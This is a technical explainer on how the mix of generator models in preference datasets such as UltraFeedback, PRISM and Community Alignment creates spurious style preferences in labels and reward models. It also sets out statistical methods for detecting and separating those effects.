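| Match-up | Difference in list rate | Stronger generator wins | Mean gap | Accuracy |
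|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 70% | 0.12 | 56% |
| A and C | 0.6 | 80% | 0.36 | 68% |
| B and C | 0.3 | 70% | 0.12 | 56% |
| **All pairs** | | | **0.20** | **60%** |

Both teams will find lists in 60% of their chosen responses and 40% of their rejected ones, even though nobody in this example has any opinion about lists. The prompts don't affect this calculation as long as the list rates and win rates are the same for both sets. With 10,000 pairs each, the sampling error would be about one percentage point at most, so both results would look reliable and agree closely.

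If the list rates are reversed, so that A uses lists in 20% of its responses and C in 80%, and nothing else changes, the mean gap becomes −0.20 and both teams find that lists predict the *rejected* response. The apparent preference flips even though the annotators made the same choices between the same generators.

The result also depends on which generators are paired. If the second team never pairs A with C, its mean gap falls to 0.12 and its accuracy to 56%. It would seem to have found a weaker form of the same preference, and might look for an explanation in its annotators. If it instead used three other generators that all write lists at the same rate, its accuracy would be 50% and it would find no preference.

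### UltraFeedback's attempt to separate style from quality

Cui and colleagues recognized this problem when they built UltraFeedback in 2023. They write that they chose models from several series, and models with different sizes and training data within a series, so that one style of text would appear at different levels of quality. One series could then beat or lose to another depending on the sizes of the models, and they expected this to prevent a spurious correlation between style and quality.

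Including both sizes of each model series in a pool can cancel a style difference. Suppose series S uses lists in 80% of its responses and series T in 20%, regardless of model size. Each series has a large and a small model. Large models beat small ones 80% of the time, and models of equal size are evenly matched. If the pool contains only large S and small T, lists are 36 percentage points more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and a rule that picks the response with a list, guessing at random on ties, is 68% accurate. If the pool contains all four models, the comparisons between large T and small S produce an equal gap in the opposite direction. The other comparisons produce no gap, so the rule's accuracy falls to 50%.

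Even when the balance isn't exact, including several model sizes can supply combinations of features that would otherwise be missing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that to separate the effects of two features, a dataset needs examples of every combination, a condition they call latent positivity. If every response with a list were accurate and every response without one were inaccurate, no amount of data would reveal which feature the annotators liked. A weak model that writes lists would help separate the two by adding inaccurate responses with lists.

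But reward models learn slowly from rare combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated labels from a known formula that gave instruction following three times the weight of truthfulness, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. On new responses where the correlation was negative, the reward models' accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated scores, 59.7% after training at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8% at 0.9. On new responses with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy stayed between 67% and 70%, so an ordinary test would barely have shown the problem. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63. A style habit that correlates with quality should cause the same difficulty, though neither of these scores measures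 style.

The real pool only partly meets the conditions for cancelling. Eight of its 17 models belong to families with several sizes: two UltraLM, three WizardLM and three Llama 2 chat models. Bard, MPT, Falcon, StarChat and Pythia each have one model in the pool, so each of their styles appears at only one level of quality.

The most important omission from the pool is a weak GPT model, which would show GPT's style at low quality. Cui and colleagues report that the GPT series scored best on all four aspects that GPT-4 rated. Suppose the two GPT models always outrank the other 15, and the top-rated response is paired with a random lower-rated one. A GPT model would then write the chosen response for 43% of prompts and the rejected response for only 1.5%. A habit found in half of GPT's responses and a tenth of the other models' responses would have a mean gap of 0.16 and an accuracy of 58%.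 Both figures are probably lower in practice, because GPT models don't always outrank the others.

A whole model series can also be better at one thing. The Llama 2 chat models received higher scores for honesty, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the models' RLHF training. All three sizes had that training, so any phrasing that came with it, such as careful hedging, would appear alongside high honesty scores at every size.

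The design also assumes that all models in a series share one style, which is only roughly true. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a response. The classifiers were right 96% to 99.9% of the time for two models of similar size from different families, but 63% to 85% of the time for two sizes of Qwen2.5. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models in a series are therefore clearly more alike than models from different families, but their styles still differ.

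Adding smaller models from a series to a pool doesn't supply long answers of low quality if the larger models in that series are both better and wordier. When Curci and colleagues generated responses with pairs of models from the same family, Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of cases, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote a longer one than the 9-billion model in 87%. In OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a longer response than the 1-billion one only 48% of the time. Adding smaller Qwen or Gemma models to a pool would therefore strengthen the link between length and quality, while adding smaller OLMo models would not.

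UltraFeedback draws the principles in its prompts at random, regardless of the model, so they can blur the differences between generators but won't reverse an advantage that a whole model series has.

What did the design achieve? Zhang and colleagues counted features in a version of UltraFeedback with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. The accuracy formula holds for any set of pairs if you replace the propensities with the rates in chosen and rejected responses, so their counts convert directly:

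| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Accuracy of "has the feature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 22.5% | 24.0% | 49.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 10.9% | 11.7% | 49.6% |
| Link | 3.2% | 2.3% | 50.4% |

These are all very close to 50%. Length is less balanced. Chosen responses average 198 words and rejected ones 175, a difference of 13%, compared with 20% in a set of Chatbot Arena votes.

Links are too rare to change the overall accuracy much, so the figure for them offers little reassurance. Among pairs where only one response has a link, that response wins at least 58% of the time. A model can also favour a feature that is balanced in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, by using its implicit reward to compare responses that differed in only one feature. It favoured the version with an exclamation mark 72% of the time. They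 call this consistent with its training data, but their counts show slightly more exclamation marks in the rejected responses. The result could come from differences that cancel out across domains, or from a preference Zephyr acquired in earlier training.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes an experiment that sorted UltraFeedback's generators into strong, middle and weak groups by average GPT-4 score and trained a model on 10,000 prompts from each group alone. The resulting models averaged 57.3%, 58.1% and 57.5% across a set of benchmarks, compared with 56.8% before this training. The strength of the generators apparently made little difference to general performance. However, the benchmarks covered abilities such as reasoning and coding, so the result is weak evidence on whether mixing generators of different sizes kept style from influencing the labels.

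Zhang and colleagues attribute the low style bias to the scoring method. GPT-4 rated each response separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and they suggest that these aspects depend less on format than a general preference does. The mixture of sizes could also be responsible, and the counts fit both explanations. UltraFeedback allows a partial test, because GPT-4 also gave every response a single overall score in a separate step. Someone could label the same responses once by the average of the four aspects and once by the overall score, then compare the feature rates. Since the pool would be identical, any difference would have to come from the scoring.

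## Measuring the style differences in a finished dataset

To predict a style gap, you need each generator's propensities and win rates, and few datasets include either. With a finished dataset, you can measure the gap in the responses themselves. The work ranges from writing a few lines of code to making thousands of calls to a language model.

### Length

Counting the characters in each response shows how often the chosen one is longer, and by how much. Curci and colleagues took the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a language model had ranked responses from many generators. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from fixed pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen.

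| Source of the responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

The chosen response is the longer one in more than four out of five Qwen and Gemma pairs. For Qwen, replacing the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters, with one eight times as large left both figures almost unchanged.

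The 55% for the judged data may combine match-ups with large gaps in opposite directions, so it could be less harmless than it looks. It also reflects both the generators' habits and the judge's preferences, without separating them. If the dataset names its generators, repeating the count for each match-up shows whether the gaps cancel.

Ties can also distort the figure. The median length difference for OLMo 2 7B and 1B is 0, so at most half of the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones. Since 47.7% are longer, at least 2% must be the same length, and counting each tie as half correct raises the single-feature accuracy to about 49% or more. Discarding responses can distort length comparisons too. Curci and colleagues dropped any response that hit their limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which probably removed more responses from the wordier model and made its lead in length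 look smaller.

A dataset can be balanced on length and still have a style problem. The OLMo 2 pairs are nearly balanced on length, but models trained on them generally improved less than models trained on the judged data. That result led Curci and colleagues to look at formatting.

### A classifier given only formatting

They took responses to GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and reduced each one to 11 numbers. Ten are yes-or-no features, such as whether the response contains bold text, a numbered list or a boxed final answer. The last is the number of backslashes and dollar signs, which mark mathematical notation. They left out length because they had already measured it. They then used a logistic regression to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones using only these numbers.

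They tested the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the rest and rotating until every response had been in the test set once. They kept both responses to a prompt in the same fold because the two share much of their content, and the classifier could otherwise train on one and be tested on the other.

They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%. For one yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals single-feature accuracy (before any flip to the higher figure), because both depend only on how common the feature is among chosen and rejected responses. With several features, AUROC and accuracy can differ, since AUROC also compares responses to different prompts.

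The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length difference and 100% for another pair, included to show how extreme the problem can get.

These figures apply to maths. Eight of the 11 features are ways of writing mathematics or marking a final answer, so the same classifier would have few useful features for travel advice, where generators may differ just as much. Each domain needs its own feature list, and a low score may only mean that the list is missing the right feature.

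A high classifier score on fixed pairs reflects only the generators, but on judged data it may also reflect the judge's preference for features such as bold text. Curci and colleagues ran the classifier on two fixed pairs but not on the judged data, so there is no figure for a varied pool to compare with the 83%. Their DPO training provides indirect evidence. The models learned to rank chosen responses above rejected ones much more accurately on fixed-pair data than on judged data, a difference of about 27%, without a matching gain on benchmarks.

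### Working out which model wrote each response

Breaking any of these figures down by match-up requires the generators' names, which some datasets lack. The text itself can supply many of them.

Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, on 10,000 responses per chat model to identify which one wrote each response. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They then removed parts of the text and trained again.

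| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice therefore gives most of the evidence about which model wrote a response. GPT-4o tends to use "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude tends to use "according to" and "based on". Removing the formatting from a preference dataset would do very little to hide which model wrote each response, and a formatting classifier like the one for GSM8K can miss much of the difference between two generators. Instructing models to write plain text doesn't hide much either, as it lowered the accuracy of identifying four smaller open models only from 96.3%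 to 91.4%.

To recover missing generator names, you need labelled responses from every candidate generator, but they don't have to answer the same prompts as the responses you want to identify. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on one prompt collection was still right 90% and 92% of the time on two collections of real users' prompts. The classifier doesn't have to be a large neural network either, since a logistic regression on counts of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy for the five chat models.

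Getting labelled responses is often the hard part. UltraFeedback's labelled responses cover only one of Tülu 3's generators. Labelling Tülu 3's responses would therefore require running the other open models again, and today's GPT-4o may not write like the version used for the dataset.

Accuracy also falls as the pool grows. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) tried to tell apart text from 12 language models and human writers. Their best classifier, built on an older model called BERT, was right 71% of the time. Sun and colleagues got 91% with BERT when telling apart five models. The prompts and settings differed, so pool size may not explain the whole drop, but Smith and colleagues found that the classifier mostly confused similar models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Preference datasets with around 20 generators often include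 several from one family, so adding up the classifier's probabilities within each family should give more reliable results.

Training on the same data makes models harder to tell apart. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Many of the open models in 2023 pools were trained on ChatGPT's output, so a classifier may confuse them even when their base models differ.

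A worse error occurs when the true generator isn't among the candidates, because the classifier can only assign responses to models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. An analyst who forgot to include Grok would therefore overestimate ChatGPT's share of the dataset. Adding an "unknown" class, trained on responses from models that aren't candidates, gives some protection.

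Even a good classifier gives biased shares. Suppose generator A wrote a share s of the responses and B wrote the rest, and the classifier is right with probability a for A's responses and b for B's. The share it assigns to A is

observed = s · a + (1 − s) · (1 − b)

If A wrote 10% of the responses and the classifier is right 85% of the time for both models, it will assign 22% to A. Solving for s gives the correction:

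s = (observed − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

Here that is (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 10%. For larger pools, the classifier's full confusion matrix replaces a and b. The correction works only if the error rates in the test data also hold for the dataset.

Attribution shows that generators are distinguishable, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) gives evidence that reward models also use the difference. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM, so that each participant's pairs were in the training data for 20 models and absent for five. Of the features they tested, the pair of generators that wrote the responses was among the strongest predictors of how well the models ranked them, although the models never received the generators' names. The models ranked unseen pairs especially poorly when people had rejected a response from a generator that usually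 wins. The analysis is correlational, and the generators that the reward models favoured were largely the ones people favoured too, so some of this preference is justified.

### Finding features nobody listed

Movva and colleagues built a method that finds the differences between models and describes them in words. A formatting classifier, by contrast, can only find features someone thought to include, and an attribution classifier doesn't show what separates the models.

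It begins by turning each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracting one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from a short list of ingredients:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a fixed direction that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z is the amount of that direction in one pair. Training forces most z values to zero, leaving about four nonzero per pair. The sign of z shows which response has more of the feature. If d₁ stands for emoji, a large positive z₁ means response A has more emoji than B, and a value near zero means the two have about the same amount.

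The features are only numbers at this stage, so GPT-5 describes each one in words. It reads five pairs with large values for the feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better, using +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's z values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

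These steps don't use the labels, so the features they find are the ones for which the dataset can measure preferences. A team can run the steps before paying annotators, and generate new responses if the features it cares about are missing.

The final step uses the labels to find the expressed preferences. It fits a separate logistic regression for each feature to predict which response was chosen, controlling for the difference in word count. In Chatbot Arena, 22 of the 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity test, and only seven of those predicted the votes. In Community Alignment, the feature for whether an answer depends on the user's circumstances was measurable in 12% of pairs but changed the win rate by only 1 percentage point.

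Movva and colleagues compared predictions from 32 features with those of a full reward model trained on the same data. Averaged over five datasets, the AUROC was 0.67 for the features and 0.77 for the reward model. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so in some datasets they don't capture most of what a reward model learns.

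A description can pass the fidelity test and still be poor. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be significant, but the description would account for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Most descriptions do better, but checking the fidelity score and reading some pairs is worthwhile before relying on a label. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so their results don't cover the kind of gap that Curci and colleagues found on GSM8K.

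Expressed preferences are even easier to misread. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, as in an answer about outfits for a formal event that recommended renting or buying second-hand. The generator had instructions to express diverse values and apparently did so whether or not they fitted the question. From the win rate alone, a reader could conclude that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

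### PRISM and Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues' features quantify the earlier contrast between PRISM, with 21 models, and Community Alignment, with one. In PRISM, 20% of pairs differed in whether a response declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic, and 23% in whether it asserted a definite opinion. In Community Alignment, 15% of pairs differed in whether a response gave practical steps or advice about mindset, and 13% in whether it recommended unusual or popular options.

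*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describe datasets that share an instruction to talk about values but differ in several other ways, so comparing them is not a clean experiment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | Up to four responses, from different models | Three from Llama 3.3 70B prompted for diverse values, plus one default Llama response |
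| Later turns | Two responses from the model that won the first turn | Four responses from the same Llama model |
| Conversation topics | Values, controversy or anything | Values, with some prompts supplied |
| Annotators | 1,500 people born in 75 countries, writing in English | 3,603 people in five countries, with 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Label | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | One favourite out of four |

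The shared instruction covers only part of PRISM. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about values, two about something controversial and two about anything. A cautious model is most likely to refuse controversial prompts, so some of PRISM's variation in refusals may come from its prompts.

PRISM also has fewer comparisons between models than one might expect from its 21 models. Only 8,011 of its 27,172 turns (29%) are first turns, and in every later turn one model wrote both responses. If each turn supplies one pair, about 70% of the pairs have the same generator on both sides. If every possible pairing counts, about 70% have different generators, because the four responses in a first turn make six pairs. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. That limit leaves little room for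 headings and long lists, so PRISM's responses differ in style mostly by tone.

Community Alignment is only approximately a single-generator dataset, because the default Llama response comes from a different prompt than the others. That response is in three of the six possible first-turn pairs, and changing the prompt can change a model's style as much as its content. This weakens the earlier inference from the 48% penalty for paragraphs. The penalty can't come from differences between models, but it could come partly from differences between prompts, if the default response used more bullet points and also answered more directly. Repeating the analysis without the default responses would show whether it does.

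Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the sampling method. They kept PRISM's first-turn prompts and compared three sets of responses: the originals from 21 models, independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and groups of four that the same Llama model wrote together when asked for diverse values. GPT-4o labelled all three sets, each time choosing the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular. The researchers then trained models on each set and used GPT-4o again to measure how far the models had moved towards that value.

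Models fine-tuned on the original responses or the independent samples beat their untrained versions only about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the diverse sets won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Prompts and annotators can't explain the difference, because both stayed the same. Using 21 generators gave almost no advantage over using one, since all of them lean towards the same values by default. In a separate set of everyday prompts, four independent samples from a model included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and asking for diverse values raised this to 60%.

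The experiment supports half of Movva and colleagues' explanation, that the sampling method determines whether a dataset can measure differences in values. It didn't test the other half, that mixing models causes the differences in tone and refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They applied a version of the same autoencoder method to both datasets to compare pairs that were easy for reward models with pairs that were hard. They found clear differences in PRISM but not in Community Alignment, probably because responses from a single model differ more subtly. Formatting still came up repeatedly in Community Alignment, so its responses do vary in style, though less than PRISM's.

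### Comparing two datasets feature by feature

The autoencoder learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so feature 7 in one doesn't correspond to feature 7 in another. Comparing datasets requires one fixed list of features. Movva and colleagues chose 12 that were general enough to apply widely. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, they had a language model mark which response showed each feature more. A script can mark formatting features.

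The marks give a gap for each feature, the share of pairs where the chosen response has more of it minus the share where the rejected one does. This gap has two parts:

gap = v · (2w − 1)

Here v is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the feature, which determines how much the dataset can measure. Among those pairs, w is how often the response with more of the feature wins, which reflects the preference in the labels. For the two imaginary teams with identical generators, v was 74% and w was 69%, giving a gap of 0.28. Reporting v separately is useful because two datasets can have the same gap with different values of v and w.

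Each dataset then has a list of gaps, and the obvious next step is to correlate the lists. The ordinary correlation coefficient has a serious flaw here, which a made-up example shows:

| Feature | Gap in dataset A | Gap in dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Has a list | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Has a heading | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Has bold text | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Both datasets favour all three features, yet the correlation is −1 because it measures each gap relative to the dataset's average gap. Renaming the last feature "has no bold text" changes its gaps to −0.10 and −0.20 and raises the correlation to +0.96, even though the data are the same.

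A version that doesn't subtract the average, known as cosine similarity, avoids the problem:

similarity = Σ a·b / √(Σ a² · Σ b²)

where a and b are the gaps for one feature in the two datasets and the sums run over all features. It gives 0.86 under either name. A value of 1 means that the gaps have the same pattern, and −1 that they are exact opposites.

The measure ignores the size of the gaps, so two datasets can score 1 even if one has gaps of 0.20 and the other has gaps of 0.02. The gaps themselves should therefore appear beside the score. Small gaps may also be noise, since the standard error of a gap can be as high as 0.01 with 10,000 pairs. With 12 unrelated features, scores of 0.3 or -0.3 would be common by chance. Lists, headings and bold text also tend to occur together, so 12 features may carry the information of only five or six. If one dataset is mostly maths and the other mostly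 chat, the comparison should use matching domains.

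## Testing whether a repeated reward-model finding comes from the shared generators

Two datasets can have similar style gaps for several reasons, and you can't tell which one applies from a similarity score. Researchers have repeatedly found that reward models favour long answers and structured formatting such as lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for both biases, along with biases toward jargon, vagueness and flattery, and looked for their source in the training data.

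### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

For each of the five features, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to show more of the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because this required technical knowledge.

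Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the same pairs. On average, they preferred the longer version 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%, so the reward models didn't favour jargon but chose it far more often than people did. They preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. For lists, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

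All four reward models were trained on the second version of the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, which is doubtful. In the collection's first version, nearly three quarters of the pairs came from the Magpie sets, where the reward model ArmoRM picked between responses from a single Llama model. If the sample has a similar mix, the imbalance in most of its pairs could come from ArmoRM's scoring, but not directly from human preferences or differences between generators.

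The team then tried to remove these biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they mixed in some Chatbot Arena pairs. The preference for vague responses fell by about 30 percentage points, for jargon by 26 and for length by 15. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and general benchmark scores barely changed. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the reward models had been no more biased than people before fine-tuning. With only 100 test pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be noise.

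This shows that a few hundred pairs can change a reward model's preferences. It doesn't show where the preference for vagueness came from, because adding vagueness only to rejected responses would lower the score for vagueness whatever had raised it. Four reward models that share a training set also don't count as four replications. The team tested three commercial models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and they too disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. That is somewhat better evidence of a wider pattern, but nobody outside those companies knows what preference data the judges had in common.

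### Five explanations for one result

| Explanation | What would cause the repeated finding | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared generators | The models that win more often also have the habit | A different pool |
| Shared annotators | The same judge, or judges with the same taste | New labels on the same pairs |
| Shared base models | The reward models had the preference before training | A different base, trained on the same pairs |
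| Shared prompts | The questions suit the feature | Questions on other topics |
| Real preference | The people the model serves like the feature | None of the above |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Whether a finding reflects a shared annotator or a real preference also depends on whose preferences matter. If GPT-4o rates responses with bold text higher, that is a real preference of GPT-4o's, but a developer usually wants to know what users prefer.

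### Comparing responses from the same two generators

The simplest test is to hold the two generators fixed and check whether the feature still predicts which response wins. In the earlier example of imaginary teams, generator A writes lists in 80% of its responses, generator B does so in 10%, and A wins 70% of the time. A researcher can group the pairs by which response has a list, then compare how often A wins in each group.

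| Which response has a list | Share of pairs | A wins, if raters ignore lists | A wins, if raters like lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 72% | 70% | 73% |
| Both or neither | 26% | 70% | 62% |
| Only B's | 2% | 70% | 50% |
| **All pairs** | | **70%** | **70%** |

The totals are identical in the two cases, and the usual statistic differs little, with lists winning 69% of the time in one and 72% in the other. The rows distinguish the cases easily, because with 10,000 pairs the difference between 73% and 62% is about ten times its standard error.

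This test holds constant each generator's average quality but not the quality of each response. If A tends to write lists on subjects it answers well, A will win more often with a list even if raters ignore formatting. The test also needs a lot of data. A pool of 17 generators has 136 possible match-ups, so UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs would give about 450 for each if they were spread evenly, which they aren't. The test can't work with fixed roles, because if A always supplies the chosen response, A wins 100% of the time in every row.

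### Pairs from one generator

If the same model wrote both responses, differences between generators can't explain why one won. The Magpie sets, most of Community Alignment and the later turns of PRISM contain such pairs. Some datasets have none, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia's larger successor to HelpSteer2, in which two different models answered every prompt.

The strong preference for lists in Community Alignment passes this test, apart from the earlier doubt about the default Llama response. Movva and colleagues also estimated the preference for individual annotators. It varied more among them than any other preference in the dataset, and an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. If lists had merely tended to appear in better answers, there would be no obvious reason for a minority to prefer paragraphs. One annotator also wrote that the list format made a planned route easier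 to read. At least part of the preference for lists is therefore probably real.

Single-generator pairs have weaknesses too. A model with a consistent style may produce too few pairs that differ on the feature. Its two answers may also be so similar in quality that raters judge by formatting, which would make formatting look more important than it is in other comparisons. And if the annotator is itself a reward model, such as ArmoRM, the same question applies to it, because its preference for a feature may have come from the generators in its own training data.

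### A model with a term for each generator

A regression can combine the evidence from all match-ups, including sparse ones. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each generator its own term:

P(i's response beats j's) = σ(α_i − α_j + β·Δf + γ·Δlength)

α_i measures how well generator i does for reasons other than the measured features. Δf and Δlength are the differences in the feature and in length between i's response and j's. β, the quantity of interest, is the advantage that comes with the feature when the generators and the length difference are held constant. Only differences between the α terms matter, so the analyst fixes one of them at zero. In the last column of the table above, α_A − α_B and β are both 0.5, and length has no effect.

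In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 127,092 votes covering 116 language models from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. The figures below give the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature. The last column compares the underlying coefficients.

| Feature | Without generator terms | With generator terms | Reduction in coefficient |
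|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% | 59% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% | 45% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% | 89% |

French users' apparent preference for long sentences comes almost entirely from which models write them. An analyst who left out generator terms would report it as a real preference. Adding those terms shrinks the association with bold text by more than half but doesn't eliminate it. That association was positive in all 14 subject areas the team examined, from education to politics, so a narrow set of prompts doesn't explain it.

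Generator terms also absorb real quality, so it would be a mistake to call the whole reduction an artefact. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Zilinskas and colleagues point out that formatting may sway voters, or stronger models may organise better answers more clearly. The remaining 11% can't be read as a causal effect either, because one model's heavily formatted answers may also be its better ones.

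Adding generator terms can shrink β even when the preference is real, because the feature is measured with error. If a language model labels which responses are vague and sometimes gets it wrong, its mistakes largely average out across thousands of responses from one generator, but not when the regression compares individual responses.

A feature's estimated effect also depends on which other features are in the regression. With generator terms included throughout, lists raised the odds of winning by 16.8% when they were the only feature. Adding the other kinds of formatting cut this to 6.6%, and adding length and language cut it to 1.7%, which was no longer statistically significant. Long answers tend to contain more lists and more bold text, so the regression splits the effect among these features. Length may also reflect completeness, in which case controlling for it removes some real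 quality. Estimates for lists can differ between two papers merely because one controlled for more features.

Sometimes the regression can't estimate β at all. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static covariates, which stay the same for an item in every comparison, from dynamic ones, which vary between comparisons. The dynamic kind helps to separate an item's own merit from other effects. Suppose a feature is static, so that every response from generator i has the same value f_i. Then for any number c,

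(α_i + c·f_i) − (α_j + c·f_j) + (β − c)·(f_i − f_j) = α_i − α_j + β·(f_i − f_j)

If generator A always writes lists, B never does and A wins 70% of the time, then α_A − α_B + β = 0.85. The 0.85 could come entirely from quality or entirely from lists, and more pairs like these wouldn't show which, because any amount subtracted from β can be added back through the generator terms without changing the predictions. Some software still prints an estimate because it penalises large coefficients, and so settles on one of the many possible answers. β shouldn't be trusted without first checking how often each generator's responses vary on the feature.

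### Leaving one generator out

Researchers can test whether a single model drives a result by removing every pair that contains its responses and repeating the analysis, for each generator in turn. If only one version of GPT-4 uses a stock phrase, the phrase would lose its apparent popularity once that version's pairs were removed. Testing a habit shared by a model family requires removing every pair that contains a response from that family.

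A finding can survive this test and still come from the shared generators. In the earlier example with three generators and raters who don't care about lists, lists predicted the chosen response with 60% accuracy. Removing the strongest or the weakest generator lowers this to 56%, and removing the middle one raises it to 68%. The false preference survives every removal because generator strength and list use are linked across the whole pool. The same would happen in Curci and colleagues' case, where stronger models write longer answers.

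*Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained separate models on data from UltraFeedback's strong, middle and weak generators, which resembles removing many more generators at once. The benchmark results were similar even though the generators' average scores ranged from 4.50 for GPT-4 to 2.57 for Falcon-40B-Instruct, which might suggest that the pool doesn't matter.

But the experiment tested the strength of the generators, not their style. The researchers grouped generators by score, so one style could appear in more than one group, and WizardLM models were in both the strong and middle groups. GPT-4's ratings determined the labels in all three groups. Two models can also have the same benchmark average even if only one of them writes lists everywhere. To test style, researchers would have to train a separate reward model on each group's pairs and compare how the reward models score the same responses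 with and without a list.

### Crossing pools with annotators

The most informative design takes two or more pools and two or more annotators, and has every annotator label the pairs from every pool, with the same prompts throughout. Suppose that in pool 1 the heavy list-writer wins 70% of the time on quality, and in pool 2 it wins only 30%. Annotator X ignores lists. Annotator Y judges quality exactly as X does but also likes lists, with a β of 0.5. When only one response has a list, that response wins this often:

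| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator X | 69% | 31% |
| Annotator Y | 78% | 42% |

Changing the pool moves the result by 36 to 38 points, and changing the annotator moves it by 9 to 11. Anyone who saw only Y's labels for pool 2 would conclude that Y dislikes lists.

The design can't detect a preference that all the annotators share, so two versions of GPT would be a poor choice as annotators. It also can't detect a style that strong models have in every pool, so one pool should contain a model that often writes lists but whose responses are usually rejected.

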